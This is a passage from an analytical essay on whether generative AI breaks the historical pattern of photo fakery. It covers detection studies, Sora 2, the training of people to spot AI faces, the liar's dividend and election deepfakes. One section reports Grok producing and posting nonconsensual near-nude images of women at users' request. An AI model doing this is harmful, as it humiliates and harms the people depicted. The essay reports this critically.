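4. It compares the retrieved images in pairs and keeps only the matches that fit a single change of position, size and angle. The number of surviving matches measures how much content the two images share.
5. It estimates which image of a pair came first. It aligns the first with the second, adjusts the colours and measures how much the pixels of one reveal about the other. Then it does the same in the opposite direction and compares the results.
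6. It links near copies into a chain, and starts a new branch from whichever image shares most with those still left over.

The measure in the fifth step is called mutual information:

MI = Σ p(x, y) log( p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) )

Here x and y are brightness values from 0 to 255, and p(x, y) is the share of aligned pixels with brightness x in one image and y in the other. p(x) and p(y) are the shares for each image separately. If brightness in one image is independent of brightness in the other, p(x, y) equals p(x) times p(y), so every logarithm and the sum are zero. The two directions give different results because the system transforms a different image each time.

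Moreira and colleagues tested the search on 65 images from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, among more than a million unrelated ones. On average, 90.7 per cent of the related images appeared in the top 50 results, compared with 60.9 per cent for an earlier system. Putting the images in order was much harder. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the best complete system scored 0.853 for choosing the right images but 0.353 for linking them in the right direction.

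The team also gathered 184 cases, with 10,421 images, from Photoshop battles, a Reddit forum where people compete to make the funniest alteration of a picture. They inferred the true order of the images from the comment threads. The paper gives both 184 and 100 as the number of cases scored. Although the system received only related images this time, its best score for directed links was 0.037. Some of the originals were missing. In other cases a user had swapped one person for another who looked similar, so the two pictures were connected by the joke rather than by matching pixels. This fits Scheirer's view of memes and suggests that they will be hard to trace automatically.

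### Ten detectors

Scheirer's group also tested the more familiar tools that mark the altered part of a picture. *On the Effectiveness of Image Manipulation Detection in the Age of Social Media* (VidalMata, Saboia and colleagues, 2023) compared ten such detectors. Eight looked for breaks in patterns that should run evenly across a photograph, such as camera noise, traces of the sensor's colour filter, or the effects of JPEG compression. An object pasted in from another picture may interrupt these patterns. The other two were neural networks trained on examples.

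The team ran the detectors on 993 images that experts had altered by hand and on 6,703 images without malicious changes, a kind that earlier evaluations had mostly left out. On the altered images, the detectors' average scores ranged from 48 to 68 per cent. The score is the chance that a detector rates an altered pixel as more suspicious than an unaltered one, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

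The false alarms were worse. On unaltered video frames, one of the neural networks, RGBN, had an average error of 87 per cent, although marking nothing would have given an error close to zero. A noise-based detector had an error of 0.36 per cent on the same frames, but it scored only 52 to 54 per cent on the altered images, so it probably did well on clean ones partly because it marked very little. Pictures from social media are especially difficult because platforms compress and filter them, which can destroy the traces of editing or leave new traces that look like tampering.

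To improve detection, VidalMata and colleagues first ran the images through another neural network that exaggerated signs of editing. Six of the ten detectors then scored better on the altered images, but the scores stayed low overall.

Both papers are now dated because they dealt with edited photographs. A wholly generated image has no pasted region to find and may have no source images in any collection. But the 2023 results still affect how far the students' search can be trusted. If the available tools often performed close to chance, the laboratory could not have ruled out perfect fakes among the pictures it took to be genuine.

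In March 2025 Scheirer told ThinkND that detection algorithms still had high error rates. He advised journalists to combine them with other evidence, such as strange details in the picture or an anonymous account that posted it. Hands are one such detail, as long as generative models draw them badly. In April 2024 he told USA Today that the hands and fingers in one image showed it was most likely AI-generated, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Walter Scheirer*, a list of his press appearances.

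He was also wary of using detectors on a large scale, because people could complain about their political opponents' satire and have it removed as fake. This position is more cautious than the 2021 article's, which focused mainly on what automatic systems would miss.

### Storytelling with AI

The fifth premise comes partly from the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss, who argued that people need mythical as well as rational thinking. Scheirer sees the internet as a place for sharing what people imagine, so he isn't surprised that they fill it with things that never happened. The convincing deepfakes that Nautilus lists in its 2023 interview are not very sinister: Tom Cruise talks about washing his hands, Nicolas Cage appears in films he wasn't in, and three US presidents play a video game together. Scheirer also compares deepfakes of the dead with spirit photography.

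He has since found more support among artists. In 2024 he organised a large gallery of AI art by professionals, amateurs and researchers at a major computer vision conference. He told ThinkND that many of them used AI to comment on AI and treated it as a new medium.

These examples show that people use generative models for some of the same purposes as the darkroom, but they don't show how much harm the other uses do. A technology used mostly for jokes can still do serious harm, as photo manipulation did to Buguet's customers. Scheirer accepts this in at least one case, since he supports state laws against deepfake pornography.

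In March 2025, Scheirer was not very impressed by AI image and video generators. He said they might replace some low-level graphic design, but he saw incremental advances and nothing hugely disruptive. No statement by him from 2026 has been found, so it is unclear whether newer models have changed his mind.

### Immerwahr's worry

Daniel Immerwahr, a historian at Northwestern University, discussed the book in The New Yorker in November 2023 and agreed with much of it. In a passage quoted by the University of Notre Dame, he wrote that doctored videos "delight, taunt, jolt, menace, arouse, and amuse, but they rarely deceive." He thinks people have good instincts for when somebody is deceiving them, according to the notes for *We've Been Wrong to Worry About Deepfakes (So Far)*, a New Yorker podcast episode about his essay.

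More troublingly, Scheirer also thinks deepfakes fail because politics relies on emotion more than evidence, and people don't need a convincing video to keep believing what they already believe.

This is a problem for Scheirer's third premise, which assumes that people will compare a fake with what witnesses know. If Immerwahr is right, many of them won't, and a genuine photograph may have no more effect on them than a fake one. Their indifference would also explain why memes spread so well without looking real, and why proving them false does so little to stop them.

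## Whether generative AI breaks the pattern

The title of the New Yorker podcast about Immerwahr's 2023 essay ended with "(So Far)", and generative models have become much better since. Scheirer's comparison with Photoshop could now fail because fakes cost almost nothing to make, or because people can no longer detect them. It could also fail because some fakes do harm even when nobody believes them, or because fakes make people doubt genuine pictures.

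### A video from one sentence

In September 2025 OpenAI released Sora 2, a generative video model, in a phone app that anyone could use. The user typed a description and got a short, realistic clip with sound. According to WBUR's *Can we even trust videos anymore?*, a radio discussion from late 2025, people made clips such as a figure skater doing a triple axel with a cat on her head. They also made so many videos of Martin Luther King Jr. that OpenAI banned his likeness about two weeks after the launch. Others faked interviews about food stamps, and Fox News at first covered some of these as real.

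Photoshop never made faking as easy as generative AI does. Its users had to learn the program, and Barrie thinks the panic over it died down because they found good fakes hard to make. Photoshop also took about a decade to spread from designers to the general public, which gave newsrooms time to extend their rules, whereas Sora went straight to the public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2025 that there would be "some adjustment that society has to go through." Hany Farid, a digital-forensics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, complained to WBUR that OpenAI had released the app first and added safeguards once it saw the damage. OpenAI replied that it puts watermarks and a record of origin on downloaded videos and acts against deceptive use.

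The volume of generated images also weakens an older defence. Farid worked on PhotoDNA, a Microsoft program that recognises known images of child sexual abuse by their digital fingerprints. It works fairly well because the same images keep circulating. But as he explains in Scientific American's *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast*, someone with a generative model can make a hundred new images in thirty seconds, and a list of known fingerprints won't include any of them.

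The best argument that generative AI doesn't break the pattern is that making more fakes doesn't mean deceiving more people. Katie Notopoulos, a Business Insider journalist, spent two days making Sora videos of herself and her friends singing in a band or falling over on roller skates. She and her friends found them incredibly funny, but "literally nobody else" did. Researchers at UC Davis studied more than 28,000 AI-generated images on Instagram and found that even the most photorealistic ones tended to show unrealistic bodies, settings, or behavior by people or animals. An earlier hit of the genre was "Shrimp Jesus", which combined Jesus with shrimp. These examples fit Scheirer's premise that obvious fakes do well. But the Instagram collection, like the search by Scheirer's students, probably leaves out the most convincing fakes.

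The food-stamp videos are harder to explain away. Farid thinks such fakes don't have to be very good, because they tell people what they already want to believe. The videos also fooled a national news organisation, and Scheirer's history is reassuring partly because such organisations learned to keep fakes out.

### What people can still detect

In July 2026 Farid said he no longer trusted his own eyes to verify images and video, according to WBUR's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026). Iowa Public Radio's version of the same item, *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026), adds that deepfakes now evade tools he built to catch them. Farid co-founded GetReal, a company that sells detection, so he has some interest in the problem looking serious. But he also runs experiments on it, and in January he said in Science Friday's *Deepfakes Are Everywhere. What Can We Do?* (2026) that people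 did no better than chance with still images, couldn't tell a cloned voice from the real one, and did only a little better than chance with video.

Farid hasn't given up on detection by other means. According to Longreads (2026), which summarises a profile of him in Science, the composite of Kerry and Fonda helped him see that the answer lay in physics. Light travels in straight lines, for example, so lines drawn from points on shadows through the matching points on the objects that cast them should all meet at the light source. A forger who joins two photographs can easily get this wrong. Farid still uses such methods for the journalists and researchers who contact him every day. These methods are slow, though, and of little help to somebody scrolling through a feed.

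Earlier training, which taught people to look for errors such as misaligned teeth or mismatched earrings, did little to help ordinary viewers spot AI-generated faces. The University of Leeds' *Learning to spot AI generated faces* reports that typical participants scored 51 per cent afterwards, on a task where guessing gives 50. People with exceptional face recognition scored 64 per cent.

*Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, which Dawel, George and colleagues published in PNAS in June 2026, reports much better results with a different method. Face generators work from something like an average of the faces in their training data, so the faces they produce tend to be more symmetrical, well-proportioned and attractive than real ones, and less distinctive, memorable and expressive. People notice these differences but draw the wrong conclusion, often assuming that an odd-looking face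 is the artificial one.

The team trained 45 people in a laboratory at the Australian National University. The training consisted of six blocks of 96 tasks, according to *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery* (Yildirim, 2026). Participants saw a face, learned whether it was real and rated it on a quality such as symmetry. Nobody told them how the qualities differed between real and artificial faces. In one test, they had to pick the AI face out of three new faces. *People can learn to spot AI faces*, by Dawel, Mah and colleagues, reports that average accuracy rose from 40 to 80 per cent, where guessing would give 33. Every participant improved, and several came close to 100 per cent. A control study ruled out practice at the test as the cause. *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud*, by MacLaurin, reports that a Canadian team repeated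 the experiment and found that less than an hour of training raised accuracy by nearly 30 per cent.

All the artificial faces came from one generator, StyleGAN3, and the researchers don't yet know whether the skill carries over to other generators or how long it lasts. StyleGAN3 creates faces of people who don't exist, and an averaged face may well reveal that a dating profile is fake. That clue is unlikely to help much with political fakes such as a deepfake of a president, which copies a real person's face.

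The participants also knew they were looking for fakes. Amacher, Banner and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security*, a report from Utah Valley University, tested people who didn't. They recruited 632 people, a politically representative sample of the United States, and told them the study was about how short videos affect opinions. Each participant watched one of four videos, which were genuine and AI-generated versions of an argument for a fictional housing measure and an argument against it. To make the fakes, the team had two researchers recite the same script, then used AI to replace one's face and voice with the other's. According to TechBuzz News (2026), this took a weekend on a student's old laptop.

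The team revealed only afterwards that the video might have been a deepfake and asked participants what they thought. Of those who had seen a fake, 16.4 per cent identified it and 58.7 per cent thought it was real. The rest, about a quarter, were unsure, so the 16.4 per cent figure can't be compared with a coin toss or with the Australian results.

Across both kinds of video, 19.3 per cent of the guesses were "deepfake". If about half the participants saw a fake, as is likely with random assignment, then roughly 22 per cent of those who saw a genuine video called it a deepfake, a larger share than among those who saw a fake.

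Scheirer finds it reassuring that the public has had a long time to get used to altered pictures. But in a Utah study, familiarity with deepfakes did not help people judge videos. Those who said they were not at all familiar with deepfakes judged their video correctly 41.9 per cent of the time, compared with 40.5 per cent for those who said they were extremely familiar. Among viewers of a fake who felt very or extremely confident, 58 per cent were wrong and 16 per cent were right. ANU's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) describes a study of 125 people that also found overconfidence.

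Scheirer could reply that his argument never relied on people spotting fakes by eye. He thinks people reject fakes of public events because too many of them know what happened, and something similar can work in private. Someone using a clone of Farid's voice once called a lawyer, from what appeared to be Farid's number, to discuss a sensitive case. The lawyer became suspicious and called Farid back, and they agreed on a code word for the rest of the case. The lawyer didn't need to hear a flaw in the voice because he knew Farid and could call him, but a viewer who sees an unknown person talk about food stamps has nobody to call. Detection by eye has largely failed for still images, so viewers' protection now depends on what else they can find out.

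### Images that nobody has to believe

In January 2026, users of X, Elon Musk's social network, were replying to women's photographs by asking Grok, the network's AI chatbot, to show the women in transparent bikinis. Grok made the pictures and posted them in the same conversation. Samantha Cole, a journalist who has covered deepfakes since 2017, told Science Friday that the targets ranged from models who work online to women who had shared a holiday snapshot.

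According to Farid, such software finds the person in a photograph, deletes the body from the neck down, and has a generative model fill the gap with a nude or barely dressed one. Robinson also combined one model's head with another's body for his *Ophelia*, but both had posed for him. The women on X had not consented, and they were still recognisable because the software left their faces intact.

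Few people can have mistaken these pictures for real photographs, since the request to make them was visible in the replies, but they still harmed women. Cole says that people severely targeted by deepfakes lose job opportunities, make their accounts private and stop joining conversations. They often don't know who made the pictures, or whether their neighbours and colleagues have seen them. Notopoulos had a milder version of this experience when, as an experiment, she let anyone on Sora use her likeness. Strangers made about a hundred videos with it, some catering to fetishes that the app's ban on nudity didn't cover.

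Scheirer can't answer this objection with an argument about belief. Most of his premises concern whether viewers accept a false claim, but a picture can humiliate someone without making any claim. His premise that obvious fakes spread further strengthens the objection, because the humiliation grows with the audience.

The better reply is that the abuse is old and should be illegal whatever the tool. The Chicago gang that sold fake nudes in 1891 had much the same idea as the makers of "nudify" apps, and Scheirer supports state laws against deepfake pornography. This reply is consistent with his history but makes it much less reassuring. The gang had to make and sell its pictures, while Grok, as Farid put it, combined production and distribution in one place and eventually made such images seem normal. High-school students now make explicit pictures of their classmates.

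Farid also gives a reason not to blame generative models themselves. Many of the requests that Grok carried out would fail in ChatGPT or Gemini because OpenAI and Google chose to block them. He advised on early versions of the Take It Down Act, a US law that gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images after a complaint, but now calls it terrible. He says the deadline is too long because everything on the internet happens in the first 90 seconds. The law also leaves victims to find the pictures themselves and doesn't hold the makers of nudify apps accountable. He would rather go after the app stores, hosting companies and payment services that keep such apps in business.

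### Doubting what is true

A recording is good evidence of an event if it would be much more likely to exist when the event happened than when it didn't. Suppose a real bribe has a 50 per cent chance of being caught on video, and forgers produce an equally convincing video in 1 per cent of cases where there was no bribe. A video then multiplies the odds of a bribe by 50. If easier forgery raises the 1 per cent to 25, even a genuine video only doubles the odds.

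Guilty people can exploit this by calling a genuine recording fake, as Rini warned. Commentators call this the liar's dividend, and CJR's *Mindless Reply* (2024) describes it as perhaps the greatest risk, ahead of convincing fakes. The tactic works best on supporters, who only need an excuse to disbelieve what they see.

Obvious fakes can also create this sort of doubt. When the United States captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, AI-generated pictures of him in custody spread online. A viewer who spotted the fakes might reasonably have wondered whether the capture itself was real.

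War makes the problem more serious. In February 2026 a Tomahawk cruise missile hit an Iranian elementary school and killed more than 150 people, most of them children, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026). President Trump at first suggested that the missile might have been somebody else's, and Iran released a video as evidence that it was American. Few Americans would take the Iranian government's word for it, so the video could persuade them only as far as they trusted the recording. CBS also reports Farid's estimate that half of the widely viewed content online is fake. That is one expert's guess, but anyone who believed it would have an excuse to ignore such a video.

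Constant scepticism takes effort even when nobody is lying. Cuihua Shen, a professor of communication at UC Davis, points out that "seeing is believing" used to spare people from questioning every picture they came across. Now each viewer has to do work that platforms could do more efficiently for everyone. She compares bad information to pollution in a reservoir, where a few people can spoil the water for all. Shen teaches media literacy but doesn't think it is enough. Platforms could limit the spread of junk, though they may profit from it. Governments could step in too, but critics of Singapore's 2019 law against online falsehoods say that ministers can use it to silence them. Scheirer similarly worries that people could use detectors to remove their opponents' satire.

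Wilde (2025) gives the strongest defence of Scheirer's general outlook in *Pyrite or Panic?*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Gavin Wilde, who once worked on Russia at the US National Security Council, accepts that deepfakes have become easier to make and harder to recognise. But he thinks the backstop for public knowledge should be institutional rather than digital. In the podcast *Rethinking Deepfake Response with Gavin Wilde* (Sherman, Wilde and Patja, 2025), he also looks back over centuries of fakery and earlier changes in audiovisual media, much as Scheirer does.

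Courts show how this can work. When Farid testifies, he tells the jury which trace he looked for and shows them that he found it, rather than asking them to trust a computer's verdict. The other side can challenge him, so the jury relies on the procedure as well as on the picture. If Wilde is right, large numbers of fakes need not destroy public knowledge, provided that people still trust institutions such as courts and news agencies to sort through them.

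Tech Policy Press agrees that authenticity depends on institutions, but observes that those institutions are eroding. A certificate of origin, such as the one OpenAI attaches to Sora videos, is useless to anyone who distrusts its issuer. Wilde gives a good reason not to expect better detectors to solve the problem on their own. The history of Photoshop can't settle whether the institutions are strong enough, because the newsrooms that coped with Photoshop still controlled most of the pictures people saw.

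### Elections

Elections were the main worry from the start, but there is still little evidence that AI fakes change their results. In autumn 2020, researchers showed 5,724 Americans a news feed. Some feeds included an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, who had run in that year's Democratic presidential primary, presented as a deepfake video, audio, text or a skit by an impersonator. The deepfakes deceived people no more than other fake news did, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, and participants doubted a scandal more when it hurt their own party. Carl Miller, who studies social media at the British think tank Demos, told CJR in June 2024 that there had mostly been no explosion of AI fakes aimed at changing people's views. He said influence campaigns tend to flatter people and confirm what they already think.

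Both findings support Scheirer, but they predate Sora. By 2026 political parties were using deepfakes openly. The official Senate Republicans account on X posted a deepfake of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, reading old tweets aloud, according to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* (2026). KSL found such advertisements off-putting and not very creative. By April, 31 states had laws on political deepfakes, but more than half applied only in a set period before an election, and most exempted labelled material.

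The newest study, from Utah Valley University, was published in June 2026. Participants said how they would vote on the housing measure before and after watching their video, and the fakes changed their answers about as much as the genuine videos did. Amacher and colleagues conclude that deepfakes can already influence political opinion as effectively as authentic media, and they call the threat to elections immense.

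The experiment doesn't quite support so much alarm. The team measured how far each answer moved and ignored the direction, so a viewer put off by the video counted the same as one persuaded by it. Every participant saw a video, so it's hard to tell how many would have answered differently the second time without one. The genuine and fake speakers also made the same arguments, so their similar effects aren't very surprising.

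The study shows that an artificial speaker is no less persuasive than a real one, at least when viewers know neither. A campaign could therefore fill a feed with ordinary-looking citizens who don't exist. The study does not show what effect a convincing fake of a well-known candidate would have. That is the case most people fear, and the one where Scheirer expects witnesses to counter the deception.
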